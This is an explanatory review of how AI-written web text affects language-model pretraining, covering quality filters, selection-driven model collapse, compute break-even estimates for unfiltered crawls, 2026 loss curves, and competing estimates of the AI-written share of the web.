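The explanation lies in what such a classifier calculates. An ideal one ranks each page by the ratio

*r* = frequency in the reference set / frequency on the web

Suppose one kind of page makes up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, and another makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The first kind is twice as common in the reference set as on the web, and the second is ten times as common, so the filter takes the second kind first. The resulting sample has too many pages of the kinds that are scarce on the web relative to the reference set. When researchers split a reference set into ten parts by score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the highest-scoring part and sharply worsened prediction of the lowest-scoring part.

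Nait Saada and colleagues criticise filtering but also defend it. The reference set contains poor text too, and its low-scoring part most resembles ordinary web pages. Leaving that part out can help. In one test, they built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on pages that a classifier picked using that set as its reference reached 53.8%. In their 2026 revision, they therefore argue that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad pages at scale, and advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset.

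Another of their tests is harder to rebut. If one dataset is generally cleaner than another, training on it should help a model predict even the dirtier text. They mostly found this pattern when they made text worse by scrambling the words in some documents, but not when they graded text by a quality filter's scores. The scores seem to track style and subject, and therefore closeness to the benchmarks, which is consistent with BETR's results on the 39 other tasks.

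If a chatbot's typical style grows from 1% to 10% of the web while its share of the reference set stays at 2%, the ratio of its reference share to its web share falls from 2 to 0.2. A developer who retrains the filter on each new crawl would therefore penalise the style more as it spreads, without running an AI-text detector. This requires a reference set that contains little of that style, and several popular reference sets consist partly of language-model output.

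### A better model, or the same model sooner

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two benefits of curation that a compute multiplier combines. Curation brings advancement if it improves the best result a model can reach with unlimited data, and acceleration if it only gets the model to the same result with less data. An advantage from acceleration fades as training continues.

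Their central argument is that curation can improve a model only where the training data differs from the text on which developers will judge the model, and only if the pool contains pages that reduce the difference. Training minimises average error on the training data, so if the two distributions already match, training on all the data eventually finds the best available model, and no selection can do better.

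Their experiments fit this account. They trained 160-million-parameter models on seven kinds of text and tested them on the same seven, weighted equally. Five methods for choosing the mix ended with perplexities between 19.66 and 20.17, compared with 19.71 for equal shares. One of the methods had led by 3.5 partway through training. When they removed one web source from training and used it as the target, all five methods cut perplexity from 49.2 to about 40 or 41, and the lead lasted to the end of training.

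Selecting individual examples gave a similar result. When the pool was mathematical web pages and the target was similar pages, no selection method clearly beat training on the whole pool. When the target was a set of worked problems, the two methods that used those problems to select data raised average accuracy from 17.2% to 27.1% and 31.3%, while three that ignored them fell below 17.2%. The models were small and the training runs short, so a lead that lasts to the end of a run may still shrink with further training.

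A raw crawl differs greatly from what developers want a model to be good at, so there is room for real progress in web filtering. Wang and colleagues count the methods behind DCLM-Baseline and BETR among those that can deliver it. But their account also implies that a rising multiplier doesn't always mean better models. If the web gets worse, raw crawls move further from the target, and the same filter will show a larger gain over unfiltered text even though the resulting model is no better. Comparing filtered text from a new crawl with filtered text from an old one is a better test.

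### Selection that narrows the data

Filtering can also cause the loss of diversity that it is supposed to prevent. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, revisited the Gaussian model in which every generation's output joins a growing pool. With 100 samples a round and no selection, the pool keeps about 98% of its original variance, however long the process runs. Qiao and colleagues then kept only the generated samples closest to a fixed ideal. The selected samples are less spread out than the model that produced them, so each batch lowers the variance of the pool, and after *t* rounds it has fallen at least in proportion to

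*t*^(−ψ)

where ψ is larger the more tightly the selected samples cluster. With ψ = 0.5, the variance halves each time the number of rounds quadruples, and it eventually goes to zero. Keeping the old data, the standard remedy for collapse, no longer works.

A similar effect appeared in image models. Ten parties each held a skewed slice of the real images and used it to choose which quarter of the generated images to keep. After ten rounds on a standard image set, two of the three methods for doing this had left the generated images further from the real ones than random selection had. References that combined information from all ten parties did much better than either.

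*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a related failure in choosing variables for a regression. When earlier models supply the labels, the ranking of variables drifts, and screening discards some relevant variables, which later models then cannot use. Accumulating data helps only while the ranking based on the pooled labels still places the relevant variables above the others. Once that ranking is wrong, more data makes it more precise but does not correct it.

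Neither paper studies web text, but web filters have some of the same features. Language models score the pages, and their scores favour certain subjects. FineWeb-Edu contains far more about education and history than FineWeb does, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic text better, but Reddit posts and the general web worse. If models trained on such a corpus then score pages for the next one, the preference could grow stronger each time.

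Some features of current practice work against this. New human-written pages keep arriving, which Qiao and colleagues leave out of their model. Developers also disagree about which documents are good. DCLM-Baseline and the two versions of BETR shared only 19% of their top-tenth documents. SK Telecom addresses the problem directly by setting lower pass marks for rare subjects. Still, Turgeman and Tirer found that any fixed share of human text eventually prevents collapse, but their result assumes that the human samples represent all human writing. A filter that drops unusual human pages breaks that assumption.

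### When an imperfect verifier still helps

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects generated text before a model trains on it, such as a quality filter applied to AI-written web pages. A verifier can help without being very accurate. Suppose 30% of generated texts contain a serious error, and the verifier accepts 70% of the sound texts and 40% of the faulty ones. It is wrong about a third of the time, yet the share of faulty texts falls from 30% to about 20%. Any verifier that accepts sound text at a higher rate than faulty text reduces the share of faulty text, though it also discards some good material.

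Experiments on web pages also suggest that a classifier's accuracy is seldom the limiting factor. When Mizrahi and colleagues compared classifiers for BETR's last step, fastText predicted the intended choices correctly 75% of the time and a language-model classifier 82% of the time, yet fastText produced slightly better models. Li and colleagues also got better results from fastText than from prompting a language model to judge whether each page was useful. These results weaken the simplest optimistic argument, that smarter models automatically make better filters. Much of the progress has come from better choices of what to select for, although the German study suggests that a stronger model helps when scoring the initial sample.

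The pattern of a filter's mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose a rare subject makes up 1% of pages, and a filter accepts 20% of those pages but 60% of all others. One pass cuts the subject's share to about 0.34%. If models trained on the accepted pages then generate a new pool for the same filter to screen, two rounds of this reduce the share to about 0.04%, whereas random errors would have left it at 1%.

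The verifier therefore needs a broad reference from outside the loop. Text collected before 2023 can serve as one because it contains almost no chatbot writing, but it is a weaker guide to the newest pages, where the AI-written share is highest.

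## The case that the contest will matter little

Both forecasts so far assume that worse training text makes a noticeably worse model. A third view is that this is becoming less true, because very large models may be able to learn from bad pages without much harm, and developers who distrust the current web can train on other data.

### Training on the whole crawl

The main evidence for tolerance is an experiment on training models when developers have more computing power than text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which dataset gives the best model if compute is no constraint. For each dataset, they varied the model's size and the length of training, and took the lowest loss they reached. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better.

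They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240-trillion-token pool of pre-2023 pages that Li and colleagues had assembled. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on these samples, often repeating the same text many times. They measured loss on a cleaned web corpus, on FineWeb-Edu and on synthetic textbook-style writing. All three are tidier than a raw crawl, so the test did not favour unfiltered text.

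On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. Keeping only English pages left 28% of the tokens, a rule against repetition left 45%, and a rule requiring common words such as "the" and "of" left 50%. The full set of RefinedWeb rules left 13%, and the DCLM-Baseline pipeline left 2%.

Even after 100 billion tokens of training, the smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do as well with the raw text as with the first four of these. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the raw text than with any of the five. A billion-parameter model trained on the raw text had the lowest loss of all. The raw text went from the worst of the six choices at low compute to the best at high compute.

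The strictest filter kept only 14 million of the 670 million tokens (2%), so it may have done worse simply because it left too little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of strictly filtered text, more than the RefinedWeb version had. Raw text still gave better results once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough. Apparently, a mediocre page the model has not seen eventually helps it more than another reading of a good one.

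### How large models cope with junk

The researchers then added two kinds of junk: nonsense made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, and real web pages with their words in random order. At 15 million parameters, both kinds raised the loss. At 330 million, models that also read scrambled pages eventually did better than those trained on the original sample alone. The exception was the mix with eight times as much scrambled text as ordinary text, where loss was still falling when training stopped. In a scrambled page, "France" still appears near "Paris", so a large enough model can learn something from it. The nonsense mostly did slight harm, which shrank as models grew.

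Mohri and colleagues offer a simple linear model as an explanation. It must learn several tasks at once but has room for only *r* independent patterns. Suppose the tasks together contain ρ patterns, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ. The lowest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is then

σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ

If three patterns have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, a model with room for two drops the weakest and has an excess error of 1, while a model with room for three has none. Junk counts as one more task, and if it contributes the strongest pattern, the smaller model learns that pattern and drops a useful one. The larger model has room for both.

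The proof requires that the inputs alone reveal which task an example belongs to, and the experiments suggest that this condition matters in practice too. The models trained with scrambled pages lost their advantage on the first token of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the page is scrambled. So tolerance also depends on telling good pages from bad ones, though the model does this during training and nobody has to discard any pages. The model can easily recognize nonsense words, but it has much less evidence for sorting a fluent AI-written article.

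### When the raw crawl would win

Filters remain useful for now because the compute needed for raw text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the amount of text. With a billion-parameter model, raw text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training. With an 80-million-parameter model and the largest sample, raw text never caught up.

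To extrapolate to the full pool, Mohri and colleagues fixed the balance between model size and training length, found the break-even point for each model size, and fitted a power law to the results. They did this once with 600 training tokens per parameter and once with four passes over the pool. Both fits put the break-even point for all 240 trillion tokens near 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training compute).

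The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the first version implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on 42 passes through the pool, and the second implies one of about 170 trillion parameters. The full pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments.

For comparison, the paper puts today's largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, citing a document that xAI published in August 2025. The gap is a factor of 2,000. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, closing it takes log(2,000)/log(*g*) years.

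| Yearly growth in compute | Years to close the gap | Break-even date, counting from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.7 | spring 2030 |
| 3 times | 6.9 | mid-2032 |
| 2 times | 11.0 | mid-2036 |

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026), which thinks the trend can continue through 2030. But training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a run in spring 2030 would cost about 370 times as much as one in August 2025. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which implies roughly threefold growth a year and a break-even date around 2032. The date would be later still if developers spent a rising share of their compute on reinforcement learning, because only pretraining counts towards the threshold.

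Filters will probably loosen long before they disappear. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* presents BETR, a method that picks pages resembling benchmark questions, and reports that the best share of tokens to keep rises from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³, even when the model reads each page only once. If the share kept growing at that pace, it would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At half the pace (on a logarithmic scale), it would reach 100% at about 10²⁶ FLOP, still below today's largest runs.

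These figures concern pages that had already been through basic cleaning, so they don't necessarily contradict the threshold of 10³⁰. In one of the two pools, "everything" means the roughly one-tenth of the raw text that passed RefinedWeb's rules. Ranking pages by quality may therefore stop helping well before removing obvious rubbish does. The BETR experiments also stopped at 10²² FLOP, so even the 30% figure is an extrapolation.

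Patel and Han (2026) reached a similar view in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on each year's public datasets with each year's public model designs. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They suspect, however, that the data gains are smaller in large models, which have spare capacity. Their runs stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so they did not test this on large models.

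### Errors in good prose

Neither kind of junk in these experiments contained false claims in readable sentences. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages give the wrong one, and adding parameters doesn't obviously help.

One analysis of this case assumes that a model answers in proportion to how often each answer appears in similar training passages. The gain from filtering then follows from the residual-share formula, with wrong passages in place of AI-written ones. A filter that accepts 60% of right passages and 20% of wrong ones would raise the share of right passages from 95% to 98%, which is hardly worth the effort, but would raise it from 60% to 82%. The case for dropping filters therefore depends on how much of the web is already correct.

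To check, the researchers searched the pool for pages that mentioned keywords from four subjects in the MMLU exam, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. Of the rest, at least 92% supported the correct answer in every subject.

That is encouraging for astronomy and medical genetics, but these are settled subjects, and all the pages predate 2023. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether the growing amount of AI-written text will be harmful. They tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some parameters for each token, and they warn that such models may be less stable and need more careful data choices.

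### Old crawls, licensed text and generated text

Developers can also avoid the current web, most cheaply by continuing to use an old crawl. An archive from before 2022 contains almost no chatbot writing and cannot get worse, and better extraction or filtering makes it more useful.

The pool is also large enough for a good deal of training. Earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. Four passes over DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens make 15 trillion, roughly the low end of what production models are trained on. Mohri and colleagues estimate that this is still too little for a model with a trillion parameters. A looser version of the pool, filtered only with RefinedWeb's rules, holds 24 trillion tokens, so four passes make almost 100 trillion, although many of its pages are near-copies.

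Licensed books, news and reference works can add recent material from known authors, but they cover much less than the web does. A publisher is unlikely to have a page on a fault in one model of washing machine, or on the changes in last month's release of some obscure software.

Developers can also have a language model write training text. Unlike with the AI-written text that a crawler picks up, they choose the source material and instructions, and can check the output before training on it. Web pages rephrased by a language model already make up 30% of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset. Rephrasing can make a badly written page clear, but it cannot add an observation of the world that was in neither the page nor the model.

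It is still unclear how far generated text can stretch a corpus. Patel and Han say that the leading companies use it widely, but they did not test it. They warn that if it adds little, the main source of pretraining progress will stall. Mohri and colleagues suggest that its value depends on why low-quality pages help a model. If those pages carry information of their own, generated text only postpones the point at which they become worth adding. But if they mainly stop the model from memorising a small dataset, generated text may do this better.

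### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning relies much less on web text. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. When software can check the answer, the developer needs tasks rather than well-written pages.

Training after the pretraining stage has already produced large gains without better pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Progress in those years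 came almost entirely from later stages of training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared reasoning models with downloadable weights whose base versions predicted text equally well. Newer models were still more capable, improving at 52% of the pace of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this estimate is right, roughly half of recent progress does not depend on better text prediction, but the rest apparently does, so pretraining data still matters.

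### The loss curves of 2026

If the decline of the web were already seriously harming pretraining, newer base models should have stopped getting better at predicting text, or become worse at it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki was proposing loss as a shared safety measure, not testing web data, but the losses are still relevant evidence.

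Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showed in December that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

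So the fastest improvement came when the web contained more AI-written text than ever before. Any harm from that text was smaller than the gains from everything else, at least on this test.

The test is narrow, however, because OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase. AI developers depend less on the open web for code than for most subjects, since they can generate programs and run them to see whether they work. A model could keep improving at OpenAI's code while getting worse at local history, and the curve would not show it.

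The curve also has more than one explanation. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If that is right, neither the slow years nor the fast months are evidence about data quality. *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions concerns that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison, and notes that the test set is small.

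Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, but it would not isolate the web's contribution. Isolating that would require training identical models on filtered crawls from different years and testing them on human writing that none of them had seen.

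### What a model loses without the current web

A model that stops learning from the web still has the archive's knowledge of older subjects, and reinforcement learning can keep improving its mathematics and programming. But practice at solving problems can't supply facts from after the cutoff, such as who holds an office, what a new law requires or how a new device works. Le's simulation showed the same weakness, with models placing people in cities they had already left.

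Letting the model search the web when a user asks a question fills some of this gap. But the search draws on the same declining web, so its results also need filtering, and there is less time to filter them before answering.

A developer could instead combine an old archive with a small amount of recent text. If recent pages supply 5% of the training tokens and 35% of those pages are AI-written, as both Pew and Dolezal et al. estimate for new pages, AI-written text makes up less than 2% of the corpus. A detector that catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 1% of human pages would cut that to about 0.2%. That reduction would probably matter little to a large model's general ability.

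A model can learn a fact that first appeared this year only from the recent slice, because the archive predates it. The AI-written share of that slice is 35% without the detector and about 5% with it. If the AI-written pages repeat one another's mistakes, thousands of them may provide no more evidence than one unreliable source. The contest between the web and the filters therefore matters most for recent facts that few people have written about, because a developer cannot get them from an archive, a licensed library or a set of practice problems.

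## How much of the web is AI-written, and how fast the share is rising

Estimates of the AI-written share of the web run from 10% to about 50%, mainly because researchers count different pages. In the broadest study, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate an AI-written share of 23.6% for the last snapshot.

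The AI-written share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working back from the final figure gives a share of about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025.

These figures cover only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. That rule leaves out 42% of what Common Crawl captures, including most single posts, comments and reviews. The study also can't cover anything behind a login, so it provides little evidence about social media.

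### From detector flags to an estimate

Because detectors make mistakes in both directions, the share of pages they flag is not the share that is AI-written. With *s*, *d* and *f* again standing for the AI-written share, the sensitivity and the false positive rate, the flagged share *q* is

*q* = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Solving for *s* gives a standard correction, known as Rogan–Gladen:

*s* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

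Finding *f* and *d* for real web pages is the hard part. To estimate *f*, Visokay and colleagues used 30 crawls from before January 2022, in which they could treat nearly every flag as a mistake. Their main detector, the open version of the commercial product Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in these crawls and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. Bilingual pages make up a quarter of the web sample, so a raw count of flags would badly misstate the number of AI-written pages.

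To confirm that the flags were mistakes, the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

For *d*, they needed texts known to be AI-written, which the web does not supply, so they used labelled benchmarks. The main detector's developers had trained it on material from one of these. Leaving that benchmark out lowered its measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 90% to 72.5%. This choice matters a good deal. Suppose the detector flags 25% of English-only pages. With the lower sensitivity, the formula gives

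(0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) = 30%

With the higher one it gives 24%.

The published estimate comes from a Bayesian model, a more elaborate version of this calculation. It starts with a range of plausible values for the unknown shares and error rates, and gives more weight to the combinations that best reproduce the observed flags. The model lets the false positive rate vary by language, page length, type of domain and how well linked the domain is. It also lets both error rates shift once after 2021, since newer language models write differently and the web has changed. The researchers then weight each kind of page by how common it is in the crawl.

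They added a second detector, Binoculars, for pages containing English. It works on a different principle from Pangram, the first detector, so its mistakes should be independent of Pangram's. They were independent on the old pages, where both detectors flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million pages, against 5,422 expected by chance. But in the newest crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged, and in the fitted model, its flags on old-style pages were almost uninformative. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Pangram.

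The share is harder to estimate for the years after 2021, because more flags can mean either more AI-written pages or more mistakes about human-written ones, for instance because people have picked up phrases from chatbots. The flags alone can't separate the two. When the researchers allowed one shift in the error rates, the estimated share for August 2026 was between 22.3% and 24.2%, whatever the other settings. Allowing no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, they let the false positive rate drift from crawl to crawl. The recent rise then became a decline, and the final share was between 9% and 22%. The versions with the rise and the decline fitted the data about equally well.

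The reported 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% does not include this uncertainty. About 24% is still the best available estimate for pages with a reasonable amount of text, but it could be several percentage points too high.

### Where the AI-written pages are

AI writing is much more common on English pages than on pages in other languages. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for bilingual pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. Since January 2025, the share has grown by 10.8 percentage points a year on English-only pages and 4.8 on pages with no English.

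The non-English figure is the least reliable of the three. The main detector caught only 36% of the AI-generated text in a non-English benchmark, and that text came from 2023 models. The estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% depending on the settings, though the English share is clearly higher under all of them.

The AI-written share is highest on .com addresses, at 29.5%, compared with 20.4% for .net, 14.6% for .org and about 6% for both .edu and .gov. The reason is partly financial. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as advertising or a paid service, on 80% of the websites they identified as having mostly machine-generated prose, compared with 60% of other sites. One advertising account was linked to 18 of the mostly machine-generated sites, which together held more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its posts to a single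 invented author.

The share is also lower on better-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains linking to a site. AI-written pages made up 11.6% of the top tier, which holds about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. They made up 27.5% of the bottom tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two lowest tiers hold 70.5% of pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explain very little of the gap between tiers.

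A developer can therefore avoid much AI-written text without running a detector, by choosing well-linked or institutional sites. But this also excludes small sites, which are often the only source for local or specialised facts. Local news has a similar problem. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly at small local papers.

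### Why other studies give different numbers

Pew Research Center used the same open detector on English-language pages, but its figure for July 2026 was 10%, less than a third of the 32.8% for English-only pages a month later.

Most of the gap comes from correcting for detector errors and excluding very short pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English captures if they included very short pages and didn't extract the main text. Pew flagged only about 1% of pages in crawls from before ChatGPT, so it also seems to have set a stricter cut-off, which wrongly flags fewer human-written pages but misses more AI-written ones.

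Both of these are stock figures, whereas the 35% that Pew and Dolezal et al. each found for new pages is a flow figure. To identify new pages, Pew used publication dates, while Dolezal et al. used the date the Internet Archive first saved each page. The Dolezal et al. figure covers the first half of 2025. They ran a commercial version of Pangram on each page's longest paragraph, provided it had at least 100 words, and counted both AI-assisted and fully AI-generated text.

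The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the digital marketing agency Graphite published in May 2026. It covers 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors and classed 49.9% of articles from the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated. Its definition is narrower than Pew's, because an article generally had to be more than half AI-written or AI-assisted to count. Its sample is also narrower and includes blog posts and "best of" lists, which many sites publish to attract search traffic and which chatbots produce cheaply.

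The line between human and AI writing is blurred in all these studies. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that people now use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit. The strictest study on this point, by He and Govindan, tried to exclude sites where people wrote the text and a model polished it.

| Study | What it counts | Stock or flow | AI-edited text | Corrected for detector errors | Share |
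|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with 500+ characters, all languages | Stock, August 2026 | Included | Yes | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | Stock, August 2026 | Included | Yes | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | Stock, July 2026 | Included if substantial | No | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | Flow, from the July 2026 crawl | Included if substantial | No | 35% |
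| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites | Flow, first half of 2025 | Included | No | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | Flow, first quarter of 2026 | Included if most of the article | No, but error rates measured | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites that are mostly AI-written | Flow, January to July 2026 | Mostly excluded | No, treated as a lower bound | 20.9% |

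Different definitions don't fully explain why the estimates differ. Pew's two figures are consistent if about a quarter of English pages date from after ChatGPT's release. If the detector flags 35% of those pages and mistakenly flags 1% of the older ones, it flags roughly 10% overall. But if only a quarter of pages are that new, AI-written text could not make up 32.8% of all pages, even if chatbots had written every new one.

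Pages with a substantial amount of text may be newer on average than the rest. The true AI-written share of new pages may be well above 35%, since neither Pew nor Dolezal and colleagues corrected for missed pages, and the few pages that carry dates may be unusual. Alternatively, the 32.8% may be too high. Some combination of these seems likely. For new English pages with a reasonable amount of text, a range of 35% to 50% is safer than any single figure.

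### What this means for training corpora

Long pages matter more than short ones because they contain more tokens for developers to train on, and they are also more often AI-written. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more are AI-written, compared with 16.7% of those with 150 to 299 words and 15.2% of shorter ones. They assume that the detector is equally sensitive at all three lengths. If it misses more of the short AI-written pages, the real difference is smaller.

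If the three groups average 1,000, 220 and 100 words per page, long pages supply almost 90% of the words, and AI-written pages account for about 28% of all words, compared with 24% of pages. This assumes that every AI-written page is entirely AI-written and the same length as other pages in its group. A page that a chatbot only partly revised would contribute fewer AI-written words.

A corpus built only from the latest English crawl would therefore be about a third AI-written before filtering, but most corpora also include many older crawls. *Olmo 3* draws on 104 crawls ending in December 2024, and only about 15 of them came after ChatGPT's release. The growth rates above imply that the AI-written share of English-only pages rose from about 3% to 16% across those 15 crawls, averaging around 10%. If all 104 crawls are of similar size, about 1.5% of the whole pool would be AI-written.

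Deduplication raises this figure. A page from 2012 may appear in dozens of crawls, while one from 2024 can appear in only a few, so removing copies mostly removes old text. In *Olmo 3*, deduplication cut the pool to a quarter of its size. If it had removed no AI-written pages, their share would have risen to about 6%. The share in that corpus before its quality filter was therefore probably between 1.5% and 6%. A similar pool that ran to August 2026 would have a much higher share, because it would include 20 more crawls from the years when AI-written text was most common.

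The quality filter could raise or lower the AI-written share. A filter for educational value may keep proportionally more pages from universities and public bodies, where AI-written text is rarer. But such filters also respond to style, which may favour text written by chatbots.

Direct measurements of how much AI-written text remains in filtered corpora are hard to find. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to score a corpus for contamination from its text alone, says developers must presume that any large crawl is contaminated "to an unknown degree". The closest substitute is the study by He and Govindan, who filtered pages with the quality rules of Dolma, an open training corpus, before testing them for AI writing. Of the 117,069 sites that still had enough pages, 7.3% were mostly AI-written. Plenty of AI-written text therefore passes simple quality rules. But the figure counts sites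 rather than tokens, and without a matching figure for unfiltered pages, it can't show whether the rules raised or lowered the AI-written share.

### Accelerating or levelling off

Some early forecasts were far too high. A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). No study in the table found a share close to 90%, even among new pages.

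Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles had stopped growing. It reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, then was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. Graphite also tested whether detectors were missing the newest models, which could explain the plateau, using articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each detector missed less than 2% on average. But the test articles were unedited, and people may edit theirs before publishing.

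Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest because AI-generated articles do badly in search. The evidence is mixed. When He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025, mostly AI-written sites had a median rank of 12, just behind the 11 for other sites. Google may treat them differently. Another possible explanation is that most publishers willing to use AI for articles had already started by 2025.

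He and Govindan also found that the AI-written share of new sites fell, from 25.0% in the first half of 2025 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. This evidence is weaker than Graphite's because the 2026 sample was small and they used an inexpensive open detector that missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

The stock, by contrast, appears to be growing faster. Pew's uncorrected figures show the same pattern as the corrected estimate, with the share of .com pages flagged rising from 3.8% in early 2024 to 5.5% in early 2025 and 9.4% in 2026. Pew used the same detector as Visokay and colleagues, so a growing number of false positives could explain the rise in both. However, the share of .edu and .gov pages that Pew flagged stayed at around 1%, which counts against that explanation. If people in general were starting to write more like chatbots, that share should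 have risen too. But the .gov samples were small, and Visokay and colleagues found some growth on these domains.

Counting telltale words and punctuation doesn't require an AI detector, but the counts give conflicting results. Pew Research Center found that among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 4.6 per 10,000 words in late 2024 to 11.2 in 2026, while words typical of chatbots, such as "pivotal" and "tapestry", were no more common in 2026 than in early 2024. Language models' word choice and punctuation change from one version to the next, so neither count consistently measures how much they write.

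A flat share of new pages and a rising share of all pages are compatible, because new pages keep replacing or outnumbering old ones. Let *r* be the fraction of the crawl that turns over each year, *F* the AI-written share of new pages and *S* the share of the stock. Then

yearly rise in *S* ≈ *r* × (*F* − *S*)

If *F* stays at 50%, the rise in *S* should slow as *S* approaches it. For English-only pages, the rise sped up instead. From January 2025 to August 2026, *S* averaged about 24% and rose by 10.8 points a year, which requires a turnover of around 42% a year. In the previous two years, *S* averaged 9%. If *F* averaged about 35% then, a turnover of 26% a year would have been enough to produce the rise in that period.

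Turnover may have increased. He and Govindan compared how many new pages the Internet Archive captured from established sites before and after ChatGPT's release. The median ratio of captures after the release to captures before it was 2.3 for sites that had become mostly AI-written and 0.7 for the others. But a jump from 26% to 42% is large, and it seems more likely that *F* has kept rising outside Graphite's sample. Graphite sampled only articles, while company pages, product descriptions and local business sites fill the poorly linked tiers where most of the growth occurred. Existing sites are changing as well. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had shifted clearly towards machine-like text, about fourteen times as many as expected by chance.

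Most likely, AI's share of new English articles has levelled off near half, while its share of the whole crawl is still rising by several percentage points a year. How much of the recent acceleration is real depends on AI detectors' false positive rate, which nobody has measured on human-written pages from 2025 or 2026.

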